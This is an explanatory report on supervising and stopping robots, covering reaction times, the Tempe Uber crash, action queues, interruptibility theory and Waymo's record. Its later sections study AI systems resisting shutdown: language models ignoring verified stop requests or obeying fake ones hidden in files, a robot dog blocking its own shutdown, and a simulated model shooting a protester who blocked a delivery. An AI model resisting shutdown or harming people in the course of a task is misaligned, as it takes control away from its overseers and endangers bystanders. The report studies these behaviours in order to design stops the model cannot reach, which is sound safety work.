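The decision, $T_d$, depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. A supervisor has to set a threshold for how suspicious a movement must look before they stop the robot. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can push this threshold too high, so the supervisor lets a dangerous movement continue.

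In a pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, nine men watched a robot arm repeat a movement and hit a button when it overshot its target. They took about 0.40 seconds when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45, because a fast overshoot is easier to see. These times are close to the best anyone could achieve, since the men had practised and knew which error to expect. In an earlier Japanese experiment that Helander and colleagues cite, the arm unexpectedly moved towards the person. The average reaction time was 0.53 seconds, but the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. In that time, the arm would move 36 centimetres at 25 centimetres per second, the usual speed limit when someone programs a robot within its reach. Helander and colleagues call this limit arbitrary, and the Japanese experiment supported a limit of 14 centimetres per second.

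Reaction times get longer when the person has something else to do. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, asked people to rest a hand on a small robot and press a key when it moved. They took 0.39 seconds if the robot moved within ten seconds and their other hand was on the key. If they were reading and the robot moved after two or three minutes, they took 0.61 seconds, or 0.92 if their other hand was also away from the key. People who had to rely on hearing the motor didn't respond to 30% of the robot's starts from half a metre away and 50% from a metre and a half.

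All these experiments involved one robot and one known fault, whereas a supervisor in a warehouse also has to work out what is happening. The largest body of evidence on that comes from drivers who take over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average take-over times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. For drivers holding a device such as a phone, the mean was 3.61 seconds.

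Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.8 metres per second towards a kneeling worker, on a clean floor where it can brake at 2 m/s². Braking takes 0.9 seconds and 0.81 metres. If the signal takes another 0.1 seconds, the interruption adds up as follows:

| Supervisor | Time to notice, understand, decide and press | Time until the robot stands still | Distance the robot covers |
|---|---|---|---|
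| Alert, with the button in hand | 0.53 s | 1.53 s | 1.9 m |
| Reading, with a hand off the button | 0.92 s | 1.92 s | 2.6 m |
| Holding a phone and unaware of the situation | 3.61 s | 4.61 s | 7.5 m |

The last row may be too pessimistic, because a driver has to choose a manoeuvre as well as react. It may also be too optimistic, because most of the drivers got an alert, which a warehouse supervisor may not. If the only button is on a wall five metres away, walking to it takes another 3.6 seconds, during which the robot travels another 6.4 metres.

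A robot that detects it needs help could warn the supervisor in advance, but researchers haven't settled how early. According to reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, seven seconds' warning is too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds is adequate. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) still treat the question as one for further research. The warehouse robot would drive 18 metres in ten seconds.

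A supervisor often can't tell that anything is wrong until very late. A robot driving towards a pallet looks the same whether or not it is about to brake. If it normally starts braking 1.5 metres away, the supervisor can see that it has failed to brake only after it passes that point. The robot must then begin to stop within 0.69 metres, which it covers in 0.38 seconds, and even the alert supervisor takes longer than that to react. A robot that relies on supervision would have to start braking earlier than stopping requires, at about two metres, so that the supervisor could notice a missing slowdown in time.

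### Why watching a reliable robot is hard

Supervisors may take longer to respond than the times given for an alert supervisor, because their attention can decline as they watch. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, laboratory studies beginning with Mackworth's in 1948 found that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people who had to watch for hazards also detected fewer of them as time went on. Fukaya's participants slowed down after only two or three minutes of waiting, even when they had nothing else to do.

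In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. This effect, known as automation complacency, has appeared in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship.

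Suppose a supervisor watches 200 deliveries per shift. If the robot needs an interruption once in 1,000 deliveries, the supervisor gets some practice every week. If developers reduce the rate to once in 100,000, the supervisor waits about two years, so people supervising very reliable robots are nearly always interrupting one for the first time. Practice helps a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, drivers took back control a full second faster the second time than the first.

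One remedy is to stage failures. Fukaya notes that factories mix defective items into the goods being checked to keep inspectors ready for real defects. A robot could likewise occasionally act as if it has missed an obstacle and record whether the supervisor reacts, provided it can still stop by itself.

### The death in Tempe

The crash that the NTSB investigated happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

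| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 71 km/h. | Looks down, towards where she had put her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the pedestrian and the software classifies her as a vehicle. | Is still looking down. |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other". | Is still looking down. |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will stay in the next lane. | Is still looking down. |
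| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it. | Is still looking down. |
| 1.2 | The object is now fully in the car's path, and steering round it is no longer possible. The software holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert. | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown. | Is looking at the road. |
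| 0.02 | Is travelling at 63 km/h. | Turns the steering wheel. |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the object was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although nothing told her to. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. A one-second handover without an alert was unlikely to work, because few of the average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected were under one second. Another review, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take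 over time*, covered 51 studies and found that alerts shortened the time by about 65%.

The Volvo's own emergency braking didn't need the operator, but it was off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path with its own system active. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but British track testing with a dummy also resulted in either no collision or a much slower one.

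The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This seems right, though there was little time to avoid it. Once the car came out of a bend and the pedestrian was in plain view, an operator had 1.9 seconds to start braking fully to avoid the crash, while drivers in the takeover studies whose job was to monitor the road took 2.14 seconds on average. Braking slightly too late would still have made the impact much slower.

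The operator failed at the main task Uber had given her, but people are known to do that task badly. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and she had completed it 73 times. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. Uber also kept the Volvo's emergency braking active and phased out the one-second delay. The braking changes are probably the most valuable because they work even if nobody is paying attention.

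### Enabling switches and wireless stops

Some controls remove steps from the time line. A programmer working near a robot already holds a three-position switch, also called an enabling switch, so they don't have to reach for it. If they faint or panic, they will stop the robot without deciding to. But the switch doesn't help if the programmer doesn't notice the danger and keeps the switch in the middle position. It is also impractical for supervising a robot that is meant to work alone all day.

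Fukaya tried to remove the pressing step too, by mounting the stop button on the robot's arm so that a runaway arm would push the button against the worker's hand. People responded only slightly faster. Their hands rested on the arm and moved with it, and they still had to press the button with a finger.

A wireless stop lets a supervisor carry the button around the warehouse. In place of an unbroken wired circuit, the transmitter typically sends a "keep running" message many times a second. The receiver on the robot opens the stop circuit when the supervisor presses the button, or when no valid message has arrived within a set time. A flat battery, radio interference or a supervisor who walks out of range therefore also stops the robot.

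If that time limit is half a second, the warehouse robot can travel 90 centimetres after the link drops before it begins to brake. If the limit is much shorter, ordinary interference will keep stopping the robot, and staff may look for ways to bypass the device. Cutting power when the link drops also suits only machines that stay upright without power, as Agility found with Digit.

### Movements already in the queue

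An interruption sent through the robot's software can be delayed further because VLAs output movements in chunks. According to *SmolVLA* (2025), the robot usually carries out a whole chunk before the policy receives a new camera image. In asynchronous systems, the robot keeps carrying out the old chunk while the policy computes the next one. *VLASH* (2025) explains that robots commonly carry out only the first part of each chunk, to keep their movements accurate.

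The computing time varies with the model and the hardware. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) needs 80 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, and the robot always has enough movements queued to cover that time. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives a typical range of tens to hundreds of milliseconds for large VLAs. Running the policy on a server adds communication time, but only about 10 to 15 milliseconds in the system that *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes.

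In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), the policy computes movements in chunks of 12, and the robot carries out eight of each chunk. Computing a chunk takes as long as four movements. The policy computes the second chunk from the image at step 5 while the robot carries out steps 5 to 8. The robot then follows the new chunk for steps 9 to 16. If the robot makes 20 movements a second, step 16 relies on an image that is 0.55 seconds old. *FutureRTC* (2026) points out that queued movements fit the scene less well as this delay grows.

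Suppose the supervisor says "stop" just after the policy has started on the second chunk. If the command reaches the robot only as a new instruction for the policy, it can't take effect before the third chunk, which begins at step 17. The robot carries on for 12 steps, or 0.6 seconds, and at 1.8 metres per second it covers more than a metre. This delay alone is longer than an alert supervisor's reaction time.

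A hardware stop avoids the delay because it stops the motors whatever is in the queue. But if the queue survives the stop, the robot may restart with movements it planned for a different scene. The stop should also empty the queue and reject any chunk the policy is still computing, which could otherwise refill the queue. The policy should then begin from a new image. Real-time chunking needs particular care because it makes each new chunk continue smoothly from movements the robot has already committed to, and after a stop some of those movements never took place.

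### Robots that ask before they act

If a robot stops to ask for help, its supervisor doesn't have to notice the problem first. A slow answer then delays the work instead of causing a collision, provided the robot is safe while it waits. However, the robot has to ask at the right moments, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo that addresses this. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The method works as follows:

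1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The software keeps the options that score at or above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the statistical method that Seo and colleagues used to decide when a safety filter should treat a situation as unfamiliar. Developers collect $N$ example situations and label the correct option in each. For every example they calculate one minus the score that the model gave the correct option, and they sort these values from smallest to largest. The value in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ is $\hat q$, and the threshold is $1-\hat q$. This guarantees that

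$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

where $x$ is a new situation, $y$ is the correct option, $C(x)$ is the set of options that remain and $\epsilon$ is the error rate the user accepts. With 400 examples and $\epsilon = 0.15$, $\hat q$ is the 341st value. A new situation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that its correct option passes is at least 341 in 401, or 85%. Ren and colleagues in fact calibrate slightly more strictly, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples collected. They also extend it to tasks with several steps.

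The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often, which takes more of the supervisor's time. In office kitchen scenarios with a target of 85%, the robot needed help in 67% of cases with its main language model and in 86% with GPT-3.5.

The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, the person answers correctly, the text given to the model describes all the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last condition wasn't met in the kitchen, where the robot had a correct plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

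The guarantee also holds only on average across all situations. If metal bowls are rare, the robot could put every one of them in the microwave and still meet its target. The robot doesn't ask for help when the only option that passes the threshold is wrong. Newer work, such as Seo and colleagues' safety filter, applies the idea to movements as well as plans.

### One supervisor for many robots

If robots rarely ask for help, one person can look after many of them. Suppose a remote helper is responsible for 100 driverless cars. Each car asks a question after every 150 minutes of driving, and each answer takes half a minute. The questions then take up the following share of the helper's time:

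$$\rho = N\lambda s = 100 \times \frac{1}{150} \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$$

Here $N$ is the number of cars, $\lambda$ is the number of questions per car per minute and $s$ is the time per answer in minutes. The helper is free two-thirds of the time, so most cars get a quick answer. But if something makes every car ask after ten minutes of driving, $\rho$ rises to 5. The helper can answer only two questions a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 50 minutes, driving for ten of those minutes and standing in the street for the other 40.

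The network also adds delay. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the helper and a command takes 0.2 seconds to return, a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres in those 0.4 seconds, not counting the helper's reaction time. A remote helper is therefore poorly suited to emergency braking and better suited to responding to requests from a car that can wait.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power on 20 December 2025 and that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.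 Some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its service, and it writes that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited, so it's hard to judge whether more staff would have been enough. Extra staff wouldn't have solved every problem. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is difficult to resolve if remote assistance treats each car separately. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks. A power outage can therefore increase the demand for remote help while cutting cars off from it.

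Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. This is sensible because one piece of information can replace thousands of separate requests for help. But people then check fewer decisions under unusual conditions, and the remedy addresses only one cause of simultaneous requests. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. To provide that proof, a company would have to simulate its whole fleet asking for help at once, with roads blocked and part of the network down, because testing one car at a time can't reveal a backlog of requests.

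## Whether a learning robot has reason to accept interruption

When a learning robot is stopped, it loses the reward it would have earned by finishing its task. If the robot learns while it works, or if developers later retrain it on records of that work, training can favour behaviour that makes stops less likely, even if nobody programmed in a wish to survive. The warehouse robot that avoids an aisle where workers often press its button is an example. Researchers call this an "incentive" to avoid the stop, meaning only that avoiding it raises the expected reward. Such avoidance makes even a timely press less likely, so it matters despite Arnold and Scheutz's objection that this research misses the point because people usually press the button too late.

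### The robot that stays in when it rains

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot with two jobs. Sorting boxes inside a warehouse earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying in a box from outside earns 1 because it matters more. It rains half the time. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, and the robot earns nothing. An outdoor job is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and neglect the more important job, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

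Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data may look like an easy remedy, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour:

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy the robot is learning, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is what it does when interrupted, such as standing still. $I(s)$ indicates whether the situation $s$ calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the robot then responds. $\pi$ is safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from becoming, in the long run, as good as the best policy for a world in which nobody will ever interrupt the robot again. This has to hold while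 $\theta_t$ rises towards 1.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and both correct one entry after every step. Q-learning uses the rule

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')\Big]$$

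and Sarsa uses

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\Big[r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $\alpha$ sets how fast the table changes and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The rules differ only in the last term. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, whatever the robot actually does there. Sarsa uses the action that the robot really takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

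In the rain example, let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let each run end after one job. The robot has already learned that, once outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. It steps out, which earns nothing, and a person stops it because of the rain. The bracket in the Q-learning rule comes to $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, the same as on a dry day. That is more than the 0.6 for sorting, so the robot keeps going out. The bracket in the Sarsa rule comes to 0 on rainy days and 0.9 on dry ones. The average of 0.45 is less than 0.6, so the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with a small change to the update, which then uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

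Q-learning has this property only if the robot's records show which actions the interruption forced. If an independent safety controller cuts the motors while the policy's computer logs "carry box", the log will contain many unrewarded attempts to carry a box, and Q-learning will also learn to avoid going out. Keeping the stop circuit separate from the policy, which is good practice for other reasons, makes this mistake more likely. The safety controller should therefore send a one-way signal that marks every interrupted step in the training data.

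### What the proof requires

The proof for Q-learning requires the robot to keep exploring. It must try every action in every situation again and again, while it gradually settles on the best one. If a person stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never discover that carrying a box earns 1. For this reason $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule that works is

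$$\theta_t = 1 - \frac{c}{\log t}, \qquad 0 < c \le 1$$

combined with random exploration that declines at a similar rate.

This condition is awkward for a real machine because $\theta_t$ is how often the robot obeys when people press the button, not how often they press it. With $c = 1$, the robot ignores 14% of interruptions after a thousand steps and still ignores 7% after a million, which is about 14 hours of work at 20 steps a second. Nobody would accept an emergency stop that fails that often. With a smaller $c$, the robot ignores fewer stops but also explores less in the places where people interrupt it.

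Developers can avoid this by confining ignored interruptions to a simulator, or by finishing training before release. Orseau and Armstrong show that a policy that is already optimal and no longer learning is safely interruptible even if it obeys every stop. But a company that retrains its robots every month on records from its customers' warehouses is still training them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) adds that when one server controls several learning robots, interruptions can change the joint policy the server learns.

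The proof also assumes that the robot can get from any situation to any other. A robot that can break itself or injure someone doesn't meet this assumption, since some of its mistakes are permanent.

Another drawback of safe interruptibility is that the robot learns nothing from being stopped. If a supervisor stops it whenever it cuts a blind corner, it will try to cut the same corner the next day. This follows from Orseau and Armstrong's assumption that the designers have already given the robot the correct reward. In practice, people often press the button because the designers left something out of the reward.

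### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from the opposite assumption. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is, so a stop tells it something. The robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, and the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The incentive to wait is

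$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If the person allows good actions and stops bad ones without fail, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either way.

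Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth $9 - 2 = 7$. Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 9, because the person blocks the bad case. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, waiting is worth

$$0.9\,(1-e)\times 10 + 0.1\,e \times(-20) = 9 - 11e$$

This is more than 7 only if $e$ is below 2/11, or about 0.18. The robot gains by waiting for a supervisor who is wrong one time in ten, but not for one who is wrong one time in four.

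This limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 99%, it has reason to accept interruption only if the person is wrong at most 2% of the time. At 99.9%, the limit is 0.2%. Greater possible harm raises the limit, so at 99%, a bad outcome of −200 instead of −20 would raise it to about 17%. A robot that is overconfident or underestimates the harm it can do therefore has less incentive to leave its off switch alone.

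In this model, needless stops weaken the robot's reason to wait more than missed bad actions do. Let $f$ be the chance that the person stops a good action and $m$ the chance that they miss a bad one. Waiting is then worth $9(1-f) - 2m$, and it beats acting at once if $9f + 2m < 2$. The robot still has a reason to wait for a supervisor who misses nine bad actions in ten, a dangerous failing on the road, as long as that person never stops it needlessly. But if the supervisor stops more than about 22% of good actions, the robot has an incentive to bypass the switch, even if that person catches every bad one.

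Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also don't think a robot should defer to everyone. In their example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

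### Objections to the off-switch game

The game assumes that the robot's description of human values is correct apart from some uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when that description contains a programming error. In its model, there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has the wrong sign. A faulty robot calculates that a harmful action is good and ignores the order to shut down, and the harm is so large that no strategy gives the person an expected gain. When the shutdown is hard-coded, so that the order overrides the robot's calculations, the person can expect a gain of 0.9. But when a route bypasses the places where the shutdown button works, the faulty robot takes it, and the person loses on average.

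An obvious fix is to give the robot, on shutdown, the reward it would otherwise have earned. Carey found this brittle, because even a trivial benefit from avoiding the shutdown button is then enough to make the robot avoid it.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small rate of human error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. In one example, the robot believes that an action is worth something between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely. Acting at once has an expected value of 40, and deferring to a person who never errs has an expected value of 40.5, so an error rate above about 1.2% removes the incentive to defer. Neth also points out that a robot built on a different decision theory, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst case, may prefer not to learn what the person thinks.

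One reply is that a robot with good reason to be confident should sometimes overrule a confused person. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if people make mistakes, a robot that infers what they really want can do better than one that follows their literal orders. Even so, they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. Neth answers that overruling people is acceptable only if the robot's initial beliefs are sensible, and that specifying those beliefs is probably as hard as specifying the right reward, which is the problem the game was supposed to avoid. Neth's answer seems right, and it means that uncertainty can still be useful but nobody can rely on it alone.

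A robot may also know things that the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an assistant that has to delete files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. Code for the older version can at worst fail harmlessly, so the assistant can run it without asking and ask only about code for the newer version, which raises the average to 1.75. Even a perfectly rational person and a well-meaning assistant therefore do better if the assistant sometimes acts without giving the person a chance to stop it. A warehouse robot is in a similar position if it can see behind a shelf and its supervisor can't. If the robot could report everything it knew, it would again have reason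 to always defer, but Garber and colleagues prove that a partial report can make it optimal to defer less often than with no report.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the result applies only to a system that already tries to maximise what a person values. Nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, and a robot rewarded for completed deliveries is not one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so that the task reward affects only the choice among actions that the safety rewards already permit.

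Another approach trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes agents less useful, because they will choose at random between a short run and a long one even if they could achieve far more in the long one. This objection is serious for a general assistant, but it may matter less for a warehouse robot, because somebody else decides its working hours.

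### Large pretrained models

VLAs usually learn by imitating recordings of human operators, without rewards, a table of values or exploration, so neither theorem applies. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind these models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. The theory therefore can't be used to predict whether such a robot will resist or accept a stop. Imitation can also pass on the operators' habits, so if they steered around scanner zones to avoid nuisance stops, the policy may do the same.

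The theory becomes more relevant when developers add reinforcement learning to make a pretrained model finish more tasks. They often use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these methods, along with Sarsa, as not safely interruptible in their standard form, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all such methods can easily be repaired. Thorstad is more optimistic about trained models in general, arguing that because they learn broad concepts, a model that has learned to honour requests in familiar settings will probably honour them in new ones. This is plausible but needs testing.

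The largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and asked seven language models how they would continue, 63,000 times in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases in the three sets of tasks. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, and a common explanation was that the task took priority or was nearly finished.

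When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Qwen's rate rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. They also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always obeyed genuine requests, obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. A model may therefore ignore a real stop request that arrives as text, or obey a forged one. These tests involved no robots, and most of the models' commands were never carried out. But even 0.8% is one ignored request in 125, which is far too many for an emergency stop.

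In the 2026 experiment described in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones.

Researchers disagree about what causes such results. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated an earlier Palisade test in which models solved maths problems on a computer. Once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced. The team concluded that the model had been unsure which instruction mattered more, and that the test offers little evidence of a drive to survive. Palisade's own clearer instructions worked less well, and in the robot-dog simulations explicit instructions reduced resistance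 to shutdown but didn't eliminate it. One commenter objected that the model still reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and merely gave explicit instructions more weight. On this view, developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut that such reasoning might suggest.

The DeepMind team's explanation fits its own experiments well, but it offers limited reassurance about robots. A robot that keeps moving because of a misunderstanding is as dangerous as one that keeps moving for any other reason, and the team itself describes the behaviour as an accident risk. Warehouse staff will also give robots hurried and contradictory instructions, so a safety case can't assume that instructions will be clear.

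### When the stop lies outside the model's reach

If the stop circuit is independent of the policy, the robot stops whether or not its training gave it a reason to. Carey similarly argues from theory for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. An industrial stop circuit comes close to this and is hard to disable by force, because cutting its cable stops the robot.

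The policy's computer must not be able to change any part of the stop path, including its settings. If it can shrink the scanner's protective zone, raise the speed limit or restart the robot after a stop, the policy partly controls the mechanism meant to stop it. The same applies if the scanner's zone depends on a speed reported by the policy's computer instead of one measured by a safety-rated sensor.

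A robot that moves can still affect whether anyone uses the stop. It can avoid the places where people interrupt it, as the faulty robot in Carey's model does. It can also work where the supervisor doesn't see it, or put a pallet down in front of the button on the wall. The robot could do any of this without planning to escape control, and the relay would still pass every inspection.

People also interrupt robots by standing in their way. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, let language models control a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. In 21 of 30 runs, GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance and then went on with the delivery, while Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. The gun makes this an artificial test, and the differences between models suggest that training can prevent the behaviour.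 But a forklift truck can also injure someone who blocks its path, so its limits on speed, force and distance from people have to be as independent of the model as its stop button.

Several measures reduce the incentive to avoid stops. Supervisors can carry the stop button, so that no route avoids it. Engineers can reduce needless stops, which discourage deferring more than missed stops do in the off-switch game. To test for avoidance, developers can run the same policy many times in two copies of a simulated warehouse that differ only in whether the workers in one aisle carry stop buttons. If the robot uses that aisle less when the workers have buttons, its training has taught it to avoid being stopped.

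## What the record in service shows about tested systems

Driverless taxis are the best-documented case of a widely used system tested heavily in simulation. Waymo tests its software in simulation before release and has more than 4,000 cars on public roads, and American regulators require it to report their crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The company compares their crash rates with those of people driving in the same areas:

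| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain the gap, because the 95% confidence interval for a count of three reaches only to about nine, which would still be 85% fewer. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, where injuries fell by 48%, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

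The Waymo figures come from the crash reports that every operator of driverless cars must send to NHTSA, the road safety regulator. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. Because crash rates vary a lot within a city, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's results look slightly worse.

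Waymo's researchers published the method in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, where the latest peer-reviewed analysis covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo also publishes the underlying data, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo separately compared insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. The safety features of newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. Waymo was involved in all of these checks, but would find it hard to hide a serious crash because NHTSA can investigate missing reports.

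### What the comparison leaves out

Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete, Hawkins (2026) reported when the total stood at 170 million miles. The comparison covers only surface streets because the cars have driven too few miles on freeways. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

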